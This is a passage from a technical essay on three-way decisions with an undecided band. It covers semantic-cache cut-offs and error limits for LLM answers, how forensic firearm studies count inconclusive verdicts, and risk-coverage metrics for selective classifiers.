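- "Which trains run from Leeds to York on Sunday morning?" needs a different answer and has a cosine of 0.97.

The scores are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since the second question repeats every word of the stored one except the day. A cut-off of 0.90 accepts both questions, 0.95 accepts only the wrong one, and 0.98 accepts neither. No cut-off accepts only the right one. With two cut-offs, the cache can avoid both a false "like" and a false "unlike" only if both questions fall in the undecided band.

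Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state that no cut-off can accept a question that needs the stored answer and reject one that needs a different answer if the latter scores at least as high. Such pairs occur in ordinary use, and an attacker can also construct them. They explain that developers optimise encoders for similarity of meaning, and that an added constraint can change the required answer while barely changing the embedding.

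A better formula than the cosine might help, because the embeddings may contain information about the day that barely affects the cosine. But if the encoder has discarded the difference between Saturday and Sunday, no formula that uses only the embeddings can recover it, and the system has to go back to the text.

Unlike pairs can also score high in software reuse. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, compared functions from programs that control microwaves, water heaters and air-conditioning systems. They inspected 40 pairs that their compatibility checks had rejected. Twelve of these had a similarity of at least 0.90, although the functions could not replace each other. A microwave's idle routine and a moisture-sensor routine scored 0.962. The only borderline case, two routines that set up the same display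 through different pins, scored 0.713. The sample contained only rejected pairs, so it does not show how often unlike pairs score higher than borderline ones.

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that research on a cache called vCache showed heavy overlap between the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches. *InstCache* (2024) reports a test of GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on real user questions. GPTCache found matches for 22.00% of the questions at a cut-off of 0.9 and 17.68% at 0.95. After a language model judged the matched questions, the researchers concluded that a match did not reliably mean that two questions were equivalent.

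An imperfect match does not always spoil the answer. *KGCache* (2026) describes a cache that reuses background facts instead of finished answers. On one set of questions, every cut-off that produced any matches returned facts that only partly matched the right ones. Even so, with a cut-off of 0.95, answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the result without a cache.

### A separate rule for each stored answer

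Some of the overlap arises because a cache pools stored questions that need different cut-offs. Suppose one stored question has a correct match at 0.88 and an incorrect one at 0.80, while another has a correct match at 0.98 and an incorrect one at 0.93. No single cut-off sorts all four matches correctly, because the incorrect match at 0.93 scores higher than the correct one at 0.88, but a cut-off of 0.85 for the first question and 0.95 for the second would.

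Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026) observe in *vCache* that a fixed cut-off gives no formal guarantee of correctness, so vCache learns a separate rule for when to reuse each stored answer. The user sets a limit on the error rate, for example 1%. Whenever vCache runs the language model instead of reusing an answer, it can compare the new answer with the stored one. Each comparison adds a label that records whether reuse at that similarity would have been right or wrong.

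Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, set out the rule. For each stored answer, vCache fits a sigmoid that converts similarity into the probability that reuse is correct. The curve has the same shape as Tacheny's, but its target is a right-or-wrong label instead of a human rating. Because a few labels can mislead, vCache uses a pessimistic estimate from the curve. It then reuses the answer with probability

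error limit / (1 − estimated probability that the answer is correct)

or always, if this exceeds 1.

Take a curve with a = 50 and c = 0.9 and a limit of 1%, and ignore the adjustment for pessimism:

| Similarity | Probability that reuse is correct | How often vCache reuses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.96 | 95.3% | 21% |
| 1.00 | 99.3% | always |

At a similarity score of 0.96, vCache reuses a stored answer 21% of the time, and 4.7% of those reused answers are wrong, so the overall chance of a wrong reused answer is 1%. The chance of reuse rises gradually with the score, so the undecided region has no sharp boundaries. Fellegi and Sunter's rule also randomises, but only for results that fall exactly at a limit.

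The guarantee holds if the sigmoid has the right shape and the questions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Schroeder and colleagues report that, in their experiments, vCache consistently met its error limits and reused up to 12.5 times as many answers as the methods they compared it with.

Separate curves do not help when the scores of right and wrong matches overlap for a single stored question. In the Saturday trains example, the wrong question scores higher than the right one. After enough labels, vCache would seldom reuse the stored answer for either question, so it would avoid most of the errors but also lose the correct matches.

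### How much of the error limit does vCache use?

Cui and colleagues tested vCache on three streams of questions in random order, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. On average it reached 12% to 55% of the limit. In one of six further tests on two streams with changing content, it exceeded the limit by an average of 13%.

When vCache stayed below its limit on wrong reused answers, it ran the language model for questions it could have answered from storage. One cause is that vCache never reuses a stored answer with fewer than four labels, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved such an answer. Another is that vCache applies the limit to each question separately. A question with no good match in storage creates no risk of a wrong reused answer, but vCache cannot transfer that question's unused share of the limit to one with a better match.

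A cache could have reused at least four times as many answers as vCache within the same limit if each stored answer had its own cut-off, chosen afterwards with all the labels known. Overlap within individual entries therefore explains only part of why vCache reused so few answers. Much of the rest comes from not knowing where each cut-off should be.

Cui and colleagues built a cache called Surplus that shares labels among paraphrases and manages the error limit for the whole stream. To check its error rate, it also runs the language model on a random fifth of the questions it would otherwise answer from storage. In their tests it reused 40% more answers than vCache on the shuffled streams and stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. Improving the similarity score made less difference. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but uses a learned similarity measure, which requires labelled training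 examples. On web searches with a 1% limit, Cui and colleagues found that it raised the share of reused answers only from 3.01% to 3.17%. Surplus reached 5.95%, compared with 2.87% for its own version of vCache.

The limit also sounds stricter than it is. It applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong reused answer, not to the selective risk. Dividing the error rates that Cui and colleagues report by the rates of reuse gives the selective risk of vCache at a 1% limit:

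| Stream | Questions answered by reuse | Wrong reused answers, as a share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 0.41% | 12% |

On web searches, vCache's overall error rate was less than half its limit, but only because it rarely reused answers. About 12% of the answers it did reuse were wrong. A user who sees a reused answer would probably care more about that rate than the overall one.

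### What counts as a wrong answer?

vCache's own labels record whether the stored answer agrees with a new answer from the language model. If the model makes the same mistake twice, vCache counts the reuse as correct.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) re-implemented vCache and tested it with five small language models on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions correctly. When checked against the true answers, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong, close to the models' own error rates. These figures are extreme because the models were weak and the re-implementation used a smaller encoder than the original. When Zhou and colleagues based the cache's labels on the true answers instead, it reused answers for only 3% of questions.

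The choice of judge also affects how often a cache can reuse answers. With a 1% error limit and the benchmark's own labels, Cui and colleagues found that vCache reused answers for about 16% of chat prompts. The figure fell to about 7% when a language model judged whether reuse was correct, and to 3% when a larger model did. On web searches, the benchmark labels were also more lenient than human reviewers. An owner who reports a 1% error limit should therefore also report who or what decides that an answer is wrong.

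A stored answer can also go out of date. The question "Who is the prime minister?" has a cosine of 1 with itself, but the right answer may have changed since the cache stored one. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 43,453 questions, 10,000 of which had new answers. The cache reused answers for 15.6% of the questions, and 29.2% of those answers were wrong where a fresh search would have been right. No similarity cut-off can detect this error, because the two questions are alike.

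### What an undecided band adds

An ordinary semantic cache needs only one cut-off, because it runs the language model whether a match is "unlike" or "undecided". A second cut-off becomes useful only when the system can treat the cases in between differently, such as by asking another model to read both questions and decide whether they need the same answer.

The cost method gives the two cut-offs. Suppose that a new answer costs 1, a check costs 0.2 and a wrong answer costs 5, and that the check never makes a mistake. If p is the probability that the stored answer is right, the expected costs are

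reuse the answer: 5(1 − p)

check first: 0.2 + (1 − p)

run the model: 1

Reuse is cheapest when p is at least 0.95, and running the model is cheapest when p is below 0.2. Between these values, the system should check. The lower cut-off is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a new answer.

To see how much this saves, consider 1,000 questions with overlapping scores:

| Similarity | Stored answer is right | Stored answer is wrong | p |
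|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 196 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 250 | 150 | 0.625 |
| below 0.85 | 60 | 340 | 0.15 |

Running the model every time costs 1,000. Reusing answers only in the top group costs 820, and extending reuse to the middle group raises the cost to 1,170 because of the 150 extra errors. If the system calls the middle group "undecided" but runs the model for all of it, the cost stays at 820. Checking the middle group reduces the cost to 650.

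Most of that improvement comes from the check. If the system ignored the scores and checked all 1,000 questions, the total would be 694. The two cut-offs reduce the total by only another 44, by avoiding checks where the answer is already fairly clear. When like and unlike scores overlap heavily, the band mainly helps to decide where a better judge is worth using.

A check by a language model also makes the user wait. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* proposes a system, Krites, that runs the check in the background so that it doesn't delay the current answer. If the model approves the match, the cache can reuse the stored answer for later questions, so a mistaken approval affects only those questions. If the model wrongly approves 2% of the pairs it sees, and approved matches serve 10% of the traffic, then by the paper's formula the added errors are at most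 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2% of all questions.

A check that uses less compute may reject too many answers. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that compares the wording of a stored answer with its supporting evidence, and can reject a correct answer that paraphrases the evidence. This mistake is safe because the system then generates a new answer, but the cache saves less work.

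A band does not catch errors that score above it. The question about Sunday trains scores 0.97, so a cache with an upper cut-off of 0.95 would reuse the Saturday timetable without a check. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 would catch this error but would also send many correct matches to the judge.

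## Is an inconclusive verdict an error?

Passing an undecided case to an expert does not always settle it, because the expert may be undecided too. Firearm and fingerprint examiners have long worked with three answers: identification (like), elimination or exclusion (unlike), and inconclusive (undecided). Courts want to know how often examiners are wrong, but the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count inconclusive answers.

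A gun leaves marks on the bullets it fires and on the cartridge cases it ejects. To find out whether a suspect's gun fired a cartridge case from a crime scene, an examiner test-fires the gun and compares the cases under a microscope. The examiner first checks "class characteristics", such as calibre, which all guns of one design share. If these match, the examiner compares the fine marks left by imperfections in the individual gun. The examiner reports an identification if there is sufficient agreement between the marks and an elimination if there is sufficient disagreement, but no numerical standard defines "sufficient".

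Researchers measure accuracy with "black-box" studies, which compare examiners' answers with the known source of each item without asking how the examiners reached them. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, sent eight comparisons to each of 228 examiners. Each comparison had three cartridge cases from one gun and a fourth that might or might not have come from it. In many older studies, every item had a match, so examiners only had to pick the closest one, which is easier than real casework.

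### One set of answers, five error rates

Chapnick and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the 3D Virtual Comparison Microscopy Error Rate (VCMER) Study*, had 76 qualified examiners compare three-dimensional scans of cartridge cases. The examiners gave these answers:

| True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
| Different guns | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

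The published false-identification rate is 3/693, or 0.43%. Other ways of counting the inconclusives produce very different error rates from the same answers:

| How inconclusives count | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 3/693 = 0.43% | 0/491 = 0% |
| Not at all | 3/439 = 0.68% | 0/453 = 0% |
| As half an error | 130/693 = 18.8% | 19/491 = 3.9% |
| As errors | 257/693 = 37.1% | 38/491 = 7.7% |
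| As eliminations | 3/693 = 0.43% | 38/491 = 7.7% |

For a pair from different guns, the chance of a false identification was 0.43%, or 0.68% when counting only definite answers. The chance that the examiner failed to eliminate such a pair was 37.1%. For same-gun and different-gun pairs together, coverage was 75% and selective risk was 0.34%.

### Arguments for each way of counting

Black-box studies usually include inconclusives in the total but not among the errors. Supporters argue that an inconclusive makes no claim about the source, so it cannot be a false claim, and that an examiner who sees too little detail is right to say so. Critics object that this counts every inconclusive as correct. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) answers that objection to a study of handwriting examiners by pointing out that the study did not count inconclusives as correct identifications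 or exclusions either. This is a fair defence if readers see both the error rates and the rates of correct conclusions. Someone who sees only the 0.43% error rate may assume that examiners got the other 99.57% right, when they eliminated only 62.9% of the different-gun pairs.

Those who count inconclusives as errors reason that the technique is meant to determine the source, so an examiner who cannot do that has failed. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, the statistician Maria Cuellar compares an inconclusive to a student writing "inconclusive" in an exam, which would earn no credit. But an exam question has an answer the student could have known, whereas a badly damaged bullet may have no usable marks left. Counting inconclusives as errors also rewards guessing, because a guess can never score worse than an inconclusive and will sometimes score better. In a real case, a wrong guess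 could help convict an innocent person.

Others would leave inconclusives out and calculate the selective risk, the error rate among definite answers, which matters to a jury that has heard one. Guyll and colleagues object that the examiners themselves choose which comparisons to leave out, so a technique that rarely gives a definite answer can still score 100%. In their own study, examiners correctly eliminated 63.5% of all different-gun pairs, but 99.1% of those on which they gave a definite answer. Leaving out inconclusives also hid a difference between two models of pistol. Berettas leave fewer usable marks than HiPoints, and examiners identified 87.4% of all same-gun pairs from Berettas and 99.3% from HiPoints, but both figures were close to 100% among definite answers.

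*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) re-examined several firearm studies to see how the treatment of inconclusives affected the error rates. One option was to count them as eliminations, since in both cases the examiner has not linked the gun to the crime. But an elimination can clear a suspect, while an inconclusive leaves them under suspicion, and prosecutors may even present it as evidence of guilt.

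Another option is to report a range. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests effectively does this, counting all inconclusives as correct for the lower bound on the error rate and all as wrong for the upper bound. For Chapnick's different-gun pairs, the range is 0.43% to 37.1%, which is too wide to be much use to a court.

### Was the evidence good enough to decide?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that "inconclusive" is the right answer if the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and an error if they are good enough. A panel of experts could decide which applies. Guyll and colleagues note that this can have odd results, since an examiner who correctly identifies the gun is counted as wrong if the panel considers the marks insufficient. Panels can also disagree with one another or reach a false conclusion.

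*Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) also challenges the low published error rates. Guyll and colleagues credit Dorfman and Valliant with suggesting that an algorithm could judge whether the evidence is sufficient. An algorithm would be more consistent than a panel, but people would still have to choose its similarity measure and cut-offs.

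A commercial proficiency test from 2023 shows how hard this judgement can be. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes how examiners compared samples from one gun with four bullets, none of which came from that gun. One bullet came from a different type of gun, and 98% of examiners eliminated it. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false identifications, 48% were inconclusives and 32% were eliminations. Without the inconclusives, the false-identification rate rises to 37%.

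The test provider accepted "elimination" as correct because it was true and "inconclusive" because it was the most common answer. A member of the committee that investigated the errors bought two of the test kits. The same guns had fired the bullets in both kits, but only one kit's bullets were marked well enough for a definite conclusion. An inconclusive verdict could therefore have been justified for one examiner but not for another who took the same test with a different kit.

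*Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates two meanings of "error". "Method conformance" is whether the examiner followed the procedure, and "method performance" is how well the procedure distinguishes same-source pairs from different-source pairs. For example, some laboratories forbid eliminations based only on the fine marks of individual guns. An examiner there who reports an inconclusive for two clearly different cartridge cases has followed the method, but the method has failed to separate them. In the 2023 test, by contrast, one examiner wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusives and gave the nearest definite answer instead. This would have departed from the method even if the answer had been true.

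This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because an examiner can act properly in reporting an inconclusive that still counts against the technique. But nobody can properly check whether an examiner followed the method unless the method specifies when the marks are sufficient, and firearm examination lacks a clear standard for that.

### How much evidence is in an inconclusive?

An inconclusive verdict can also be informative. In Chapnick's study, examiners were inconclusive on 36.7% of different-gun pairs and 7.7% of same-gun pairs, so this verdict was about 4.7 times as likely when the guns were different. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive verdict would raise the probability that the guns were different to 83%.

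Guyll and colleagues found a similar ratio of 5.6, based on 382 inconclusives among 1,811 decisions. If other evidence makes the odds 10 to 1 that the suspect's gun fired the cartridge case, an inconclusive would reduce those odds to 1.8 to 1, and the probability from 91% to 64%. A jury that takes "inconclusive" to mean "no information" would leave the odds at 10 to 1. The ratio varied by gun model, from 3.2 for Berettas to 55.8 for HiPoints.

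The examiners in this study could say what kind of inconclusive they meant. Adding up the published counts for the two models shows that the three kinds carried very different weight:

| Kind of inconclusive | Same gun (911 pairs) | Different guns (900 pairs) | Evidential weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agreement | 38 | 27 | 1.4 times as likely for the same gun |
| Neither agreement nor disagreement | 19 | 86 | 4.6 times as likely for different guns |
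| Some disagreement | 1 | 201 | about 200 times as likely for different guns |

Examiners did not specify the kind for another ten inconclusives. The last ratio is imprecise because it depends on a single same-gun pair, but it is about as large as the ratio for an identification, which was roughly 170 times as likely for same-gun pairs as for different-gun pairs. A laboratory that reports all three kinds as "inconclusive" discards strong evidence that the guns were different.

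One explanation for the imbalance is where examiners place their cut-offs. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, points out that an inconclusive option amounts to two cut-offs on a scale of similarity. Suppose that the similarity scores for same-gun and different-gun pairs in Chapnick's study followed bell curves of equal width. The upper cut-off identified 92.3% of same-gun pairs, with a 0.43% false-identification rate. A lower cut-off placed symmetrically would have eliminated 92.3% of different-gun pairs, with a 0.43% false-elimination rate. Examiners would then have given about 51 inconclusives on different-gun pairs instead of 254, and made about two false eliminations instead of none. In this model, their actual lower cut-off was better only if a false elimination is at least roughly 100 times as bad as an inconclusive.

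Examiners have reason to be more careful with eliminations. Dirt, wear or a change of ammunition can make the same gun leave different marks, so disagreement between marks is weaker evidence than agreement. In a bullet study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the research organisation Noblis, almost all the false eliminations occurred when the same gun had fired two types of ammunition.

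However, 18% of examiners in the study by Guyll and colleagues never gave an elimination. They answered "identification" for all their same-gun pairs and "inconclusive" for all their different-gun pairs, so in effect, they used "inconclusive" to mean "elimination". If these examiners received an average share of the pairs, they gave about half of the 323 inconclusives on different-gun pairs. Without these examiners, an inconclusive would still have been nearly three times as likely for different-gun pairs as for same-gun pairs.

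Fingerprint examiners showed the opposite pattern in a 2011 study. They gave no definite answer on 63% of same-finger pairs and 29% of different-finger pairs, according to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025). These figures cover prints that the examiners considered unusable, and the 2011 researchers had deliberately included poor prints. An undecided answer may therefore be evidence for or against a match, depending on the field and the test items, and the strength of that evidence has to be estimated from data.

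### Cautious examiners and difficult items

Luby and Kadane estimate how many inconclusives come from differences between examiners and how many from differences between items. They imagine two studies in which eight examiners each judge four items, and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In the first, two examiners are inconclusive on every item and the other six always give a definite answer, so the inconclusives come from differences between examiners. In the second, all eight are inconclusive on the same item and on nothing else, so the inconclusives come from differences between items.

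For real studies, they calculate how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners and how much it varies between items:

examiner share = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

The share is 1 in the imaginary study with two cautious examiners and 0 in the one with a difficult item. Because real examiners receive different items, Luby and Kadane also fit a model that gives each examiner a tendency to decide, θ, and each item a tendency to be easy to decide, ζ:

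probability of a definite answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + ζ)))

They then use the variances of θ and ζ, and count the examiners' share of the inconclusives as failures:

failure rate = error rate + examiner share × inconclusive rate

They applied this to the fingerprint study and to the bullet comparisons in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). The bullet figures below cover examiners who made at least one elimination based on individual marks.

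| Comparison | Examiner share | Error rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 6.7% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 20.0% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 36.7% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 86.9% | 0.8% | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which pairs were too hard to decide. Firearm examiners comparing bullets from different guns did not. Judged by agreement, they failed about half the time, although they made a false identification in fewer than 1% of comparisons.

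The examiner share is an imperfect measure of blame. If all examiners are equally overcautious, the formula attributes none of the inconclusives to them because they do not vary. A researcher can also lower the share by adding very easy and very hard items, which increases the item variance. The estimate is unstable when nearly every answer is inconclusive. For the firearm examiners who never eliminated on individual marks, the simple calculation gave a share of 25% on different-gun bullets, while the model gave 99.5%.

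*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024), a study by NIST and Noblis, provides more direct evidence that both sources matter. In 3,156 comparisons, its 49 examiners reached inconclusive verdicts more often when the bullets were of lower quality. But 18 of the 49 never eliminated a pair of bullets from two guns of the same model, although their laboratories allowed it, according to *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025).

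Most of the participants who made no errors gave fewer correct answers and more inconclusives than average, and the working group calls them more accurate but less effective. When two examiners saw the same bullets, they gave contradictory definite answers less than 1% of the time. Almost all disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive. The group argues that these disagreements are about whether the evidence is sufficient and should not count as errors.

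### Tests disguised as casework

Examiners in a black-box study know they are being tested, and an inconclusive verdict usually carries no penalty, so they may use it more often than in real cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center tried to avoid this problem by mixing mock cases into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 such cases, but 40.3% of comparisons with a known answer ended as inconclusive. The rate was 74% when the right answer was elimination and 31% when it was identification, so the imbalance also occurs in blind tests.

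Neuman and colleagues compare an inconclusive verdict to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the instrument cannot measure a substance. They accept that an inconclusive verdict may indicate an error in the analysis, but argue that examiners need the option because current methods cannot always establish the truth.

Some examiners recognised the mock cases as tests. Undark reports that, in a 2025 analysis by Scurich and the laboratory's staff, these examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" than those who did not. This would mean that black-box studies overstate how often examiners abstain in casework and perhaps understate how often they make mistakes.

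The evidence for this is weak, however. Only three of 11 examiners recognised tests in each of the two groups, bullets and cartridge cases. Examiners were not told at random which cases were tests, so the cases they recognised may have differed from the rest in other ways. One examiner identified a test because the gun smelled too old. Other researchers have disputed the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

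### Publishing the whole table

All three-way systems raise the same counting problem, whether they match faces or grade a language model that declines a question. Their developers should publish the number of "like", "undecided" and "unlike" answers separately for pairs that are truly alike and pairs that are not. Readers can use those six counts, which they could not recover from a single error rate, to calculate every error rate in the table for Chapnick's study, as well as coverage, selective risk and the evidential weight of an undecided answer.

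Each table describes one pair of cut-offs. If the system produces scores, its developers can repeat the table at other cut-offs, which is the basis of risk-coverage measures for classifiers. If several judges give the answers, the developers should also publish each judge's answer to each item, because readers cannot tell from the six totals whether the inconclusive answers come from judges who never decide or from items that nobody can decide.

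Totals can also hide differences between kinds of item. The Bullet Black Box Working Group advises against quoting overall rates from its study, because they depend on the mix of guns, ammunition and damage that the researchers chose. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, for example, the pooled weight of 5.6 for an inconclusive is too high for a Beretta and about a tenth of the right figure for a HiPoint.

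## How well do classifiers choose what to leave undecided?

Unlike a firearm examiner, a classifier gives every case a score, so its developers can use the same test data to compare many ranges of scores to treat as undecided. If the test data resemble the cases the classifier will be used on, the comparison shows whether it abstains on the cases it would have got wrong.

### A curve from ten predictions

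Suppose that a face-matching program labels ten pairs of photographs "like" or "unlike". It ranks its answers by confidence, which here means the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. The answers ranked third and eighth are wrong. Its developers accept only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all ten |
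|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25.0% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20.0% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. This program does not benefit from abstaining on half the pairs, since its selective risk is 20% whether or not it does. With thousands of test cases the curve has smaller jumps, but it can still rise and fall.

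Each point on the curve corresponds to one value of the single threshold t, which defines an undecided band centred on 0.5. If the owner sets the two cut-offs separately, the developers can draw one curve for "like" answers and another for "unlike" answers.

### Two ways to average the curve

Researchers who compare many classifiers usually want a single number. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it as the average selective risk over equally spaced levels of coverage. For the ten pairs, the selective risks in the table average 0.177.

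Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. If the program's most confident answer is wrong, the error raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, and raises it most when the program has accepted few answers. In a test set of 10,000 cases, that error adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

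Their alternative, the AUGRC, averages the last column of the table, which they call the generalised risk. This is the share of all cases that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong. Under the AUGRC, an error at the top of the ranking counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

The difference matters when two programs make different kinds of mistakes:

| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | Right-wrong pairs in the wrong order | AURC | AUGRC |
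|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 80% | 8 of 16 | 0.177 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 8 of 16 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 12 of 21 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The program with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 makes more mistakes than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, and more often places a wrong answer above a right one. The AURC still prefers it. The AUGRC does not, because it depends only on accuracy and on how often right answers outrank wrong ones. On a large test set,

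AUGRC = (1 − r) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

where a is the accuracy without abstention and r is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one. At 80% accuracy, a random ranking (r = 0.5) gives 0.10 and a perfect ranking (r = 1) gives 0.02.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets. Switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one method had better accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a handful of very confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

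The AUGRC is therefore the better measure for comparing ranking methods, but it can mislead an owner who plans to answer only a few cases. For example, vCache kept the generalised risk for web searches within its limit, although about 12% of the answers it reused there were wrong. If the owner knows what coverage the system needs, the selective risk at that coverage is the better measure, as Traub and colleagues also recommend.

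### The best possible curve

A classifier with few errors can have a low curve even if its confidence is a poor guide to them. To separate the two, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each classifier with the best curve possible at its own accuracy. An ideal ranking places every right answer above every wrong one. If a is the accuracy without abstention and c is the coverage, the ideal accuracy among the accepted answers is

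1, if c is at most a

a / c, if c is greater than a

A classifier with 80% accuracy could thus answer 80% of cases without a mistake. At 90% coverage it would have to include some wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 80/90, or 88.9%. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between ideal and actual accuracy the selective-classification gap. The program with errors at ranks 3 and 8 is right on 80% of its answers at 50% coverage, a gap of 20 percentage points. Its average gap over the ten levels of coverage is 14.5 points. On a large test set, a classifier with 80% accuracy that abstained at random would have an average gap of about 18 points.

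Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes:

- Label noise: the input does not determine the right answer, for instance because the photograph is too blurred.
- Model limits: the classifier gets cases wrong that a better one would get right.
- Ranking error: the classifier is more confident about some cases than about others that it is more likely to get right.
- Sampling error: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate. Halving this error takes four times as many cases.
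- A remainder, which covers imperfect training and any shift in the data.

For example, suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are hard. The program has a 95% chance of being right on each easy pair and a 65% chance on each hard one, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If it ranks all the easy pairs above the hard ones, its accuracy at 50% coverage is 95%. The 5 points it falls short of 100% come from label noise and model limits, and no reordering can remove them. If its confidence is unrelated to difficulty, its accuracy at 50% coverage is 80%, and ranking error accounts for the additional 15 points.

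In this example the parts add up to the gap. In Rabanser and Papernot's formula they can add up to more, because the formula measures label noise and model limits on the cases the classifier accepts. A poor ranking lets in more hard cases, which also raises those terms. The formula gives an upper limit on the gap, so a developer cannot use it to assign an exact share to each cause.

In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and results were further from it on images that human labellers disagreed about. They also ran a small test with Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The average gap was 0.107 for a version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the smaller version, the gap was only 0.018 on the easiest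 quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Agreement can also be low because a question is hard, so this comparison probably mixes label noise with model limits.

### Why better calibration rarely changes the choice

Developers often adjust a classifier's confidence by temperature scaling. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number, T:

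probability of class j = e^(zⱼ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here zⱼ is the logit of class j. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects an overconfident network. The developer chooses T using labelled data.

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence. At any temperature T, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it. Gaps of 2 and 1 give confidences of 0.88 and 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.62 at T = 2. As with Tacheny's conversions of cosines, the classifier therefore accepts the same cases as before at any given coverage.

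With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can reverse how two cases rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one image and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first image ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. The first image has two equally weak rivals to the top class, while the second has one strong rival and one very weak one. Such swaps require closely matched logits, so they seldom affect many cases.

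An ensemble can reorder cases much more freely. It averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer for each of two photographs. If four other networks also assign 0.9 to the first answer but only 0.5 to the second, the averages are 0.9 and 0.58. The disagreement puts the second answer below the first, although the original network ranked them equally.

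Self-adaptive training changes the network itself by revising the labels of uncertain examples during training and teaching the network an extra "abstain" class. This can also change how the network ranks examples by confidence.

In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) gives results for these methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting the predictions into bins of similar confidence. Lower is better for both measures.

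| Network | Method | Average gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
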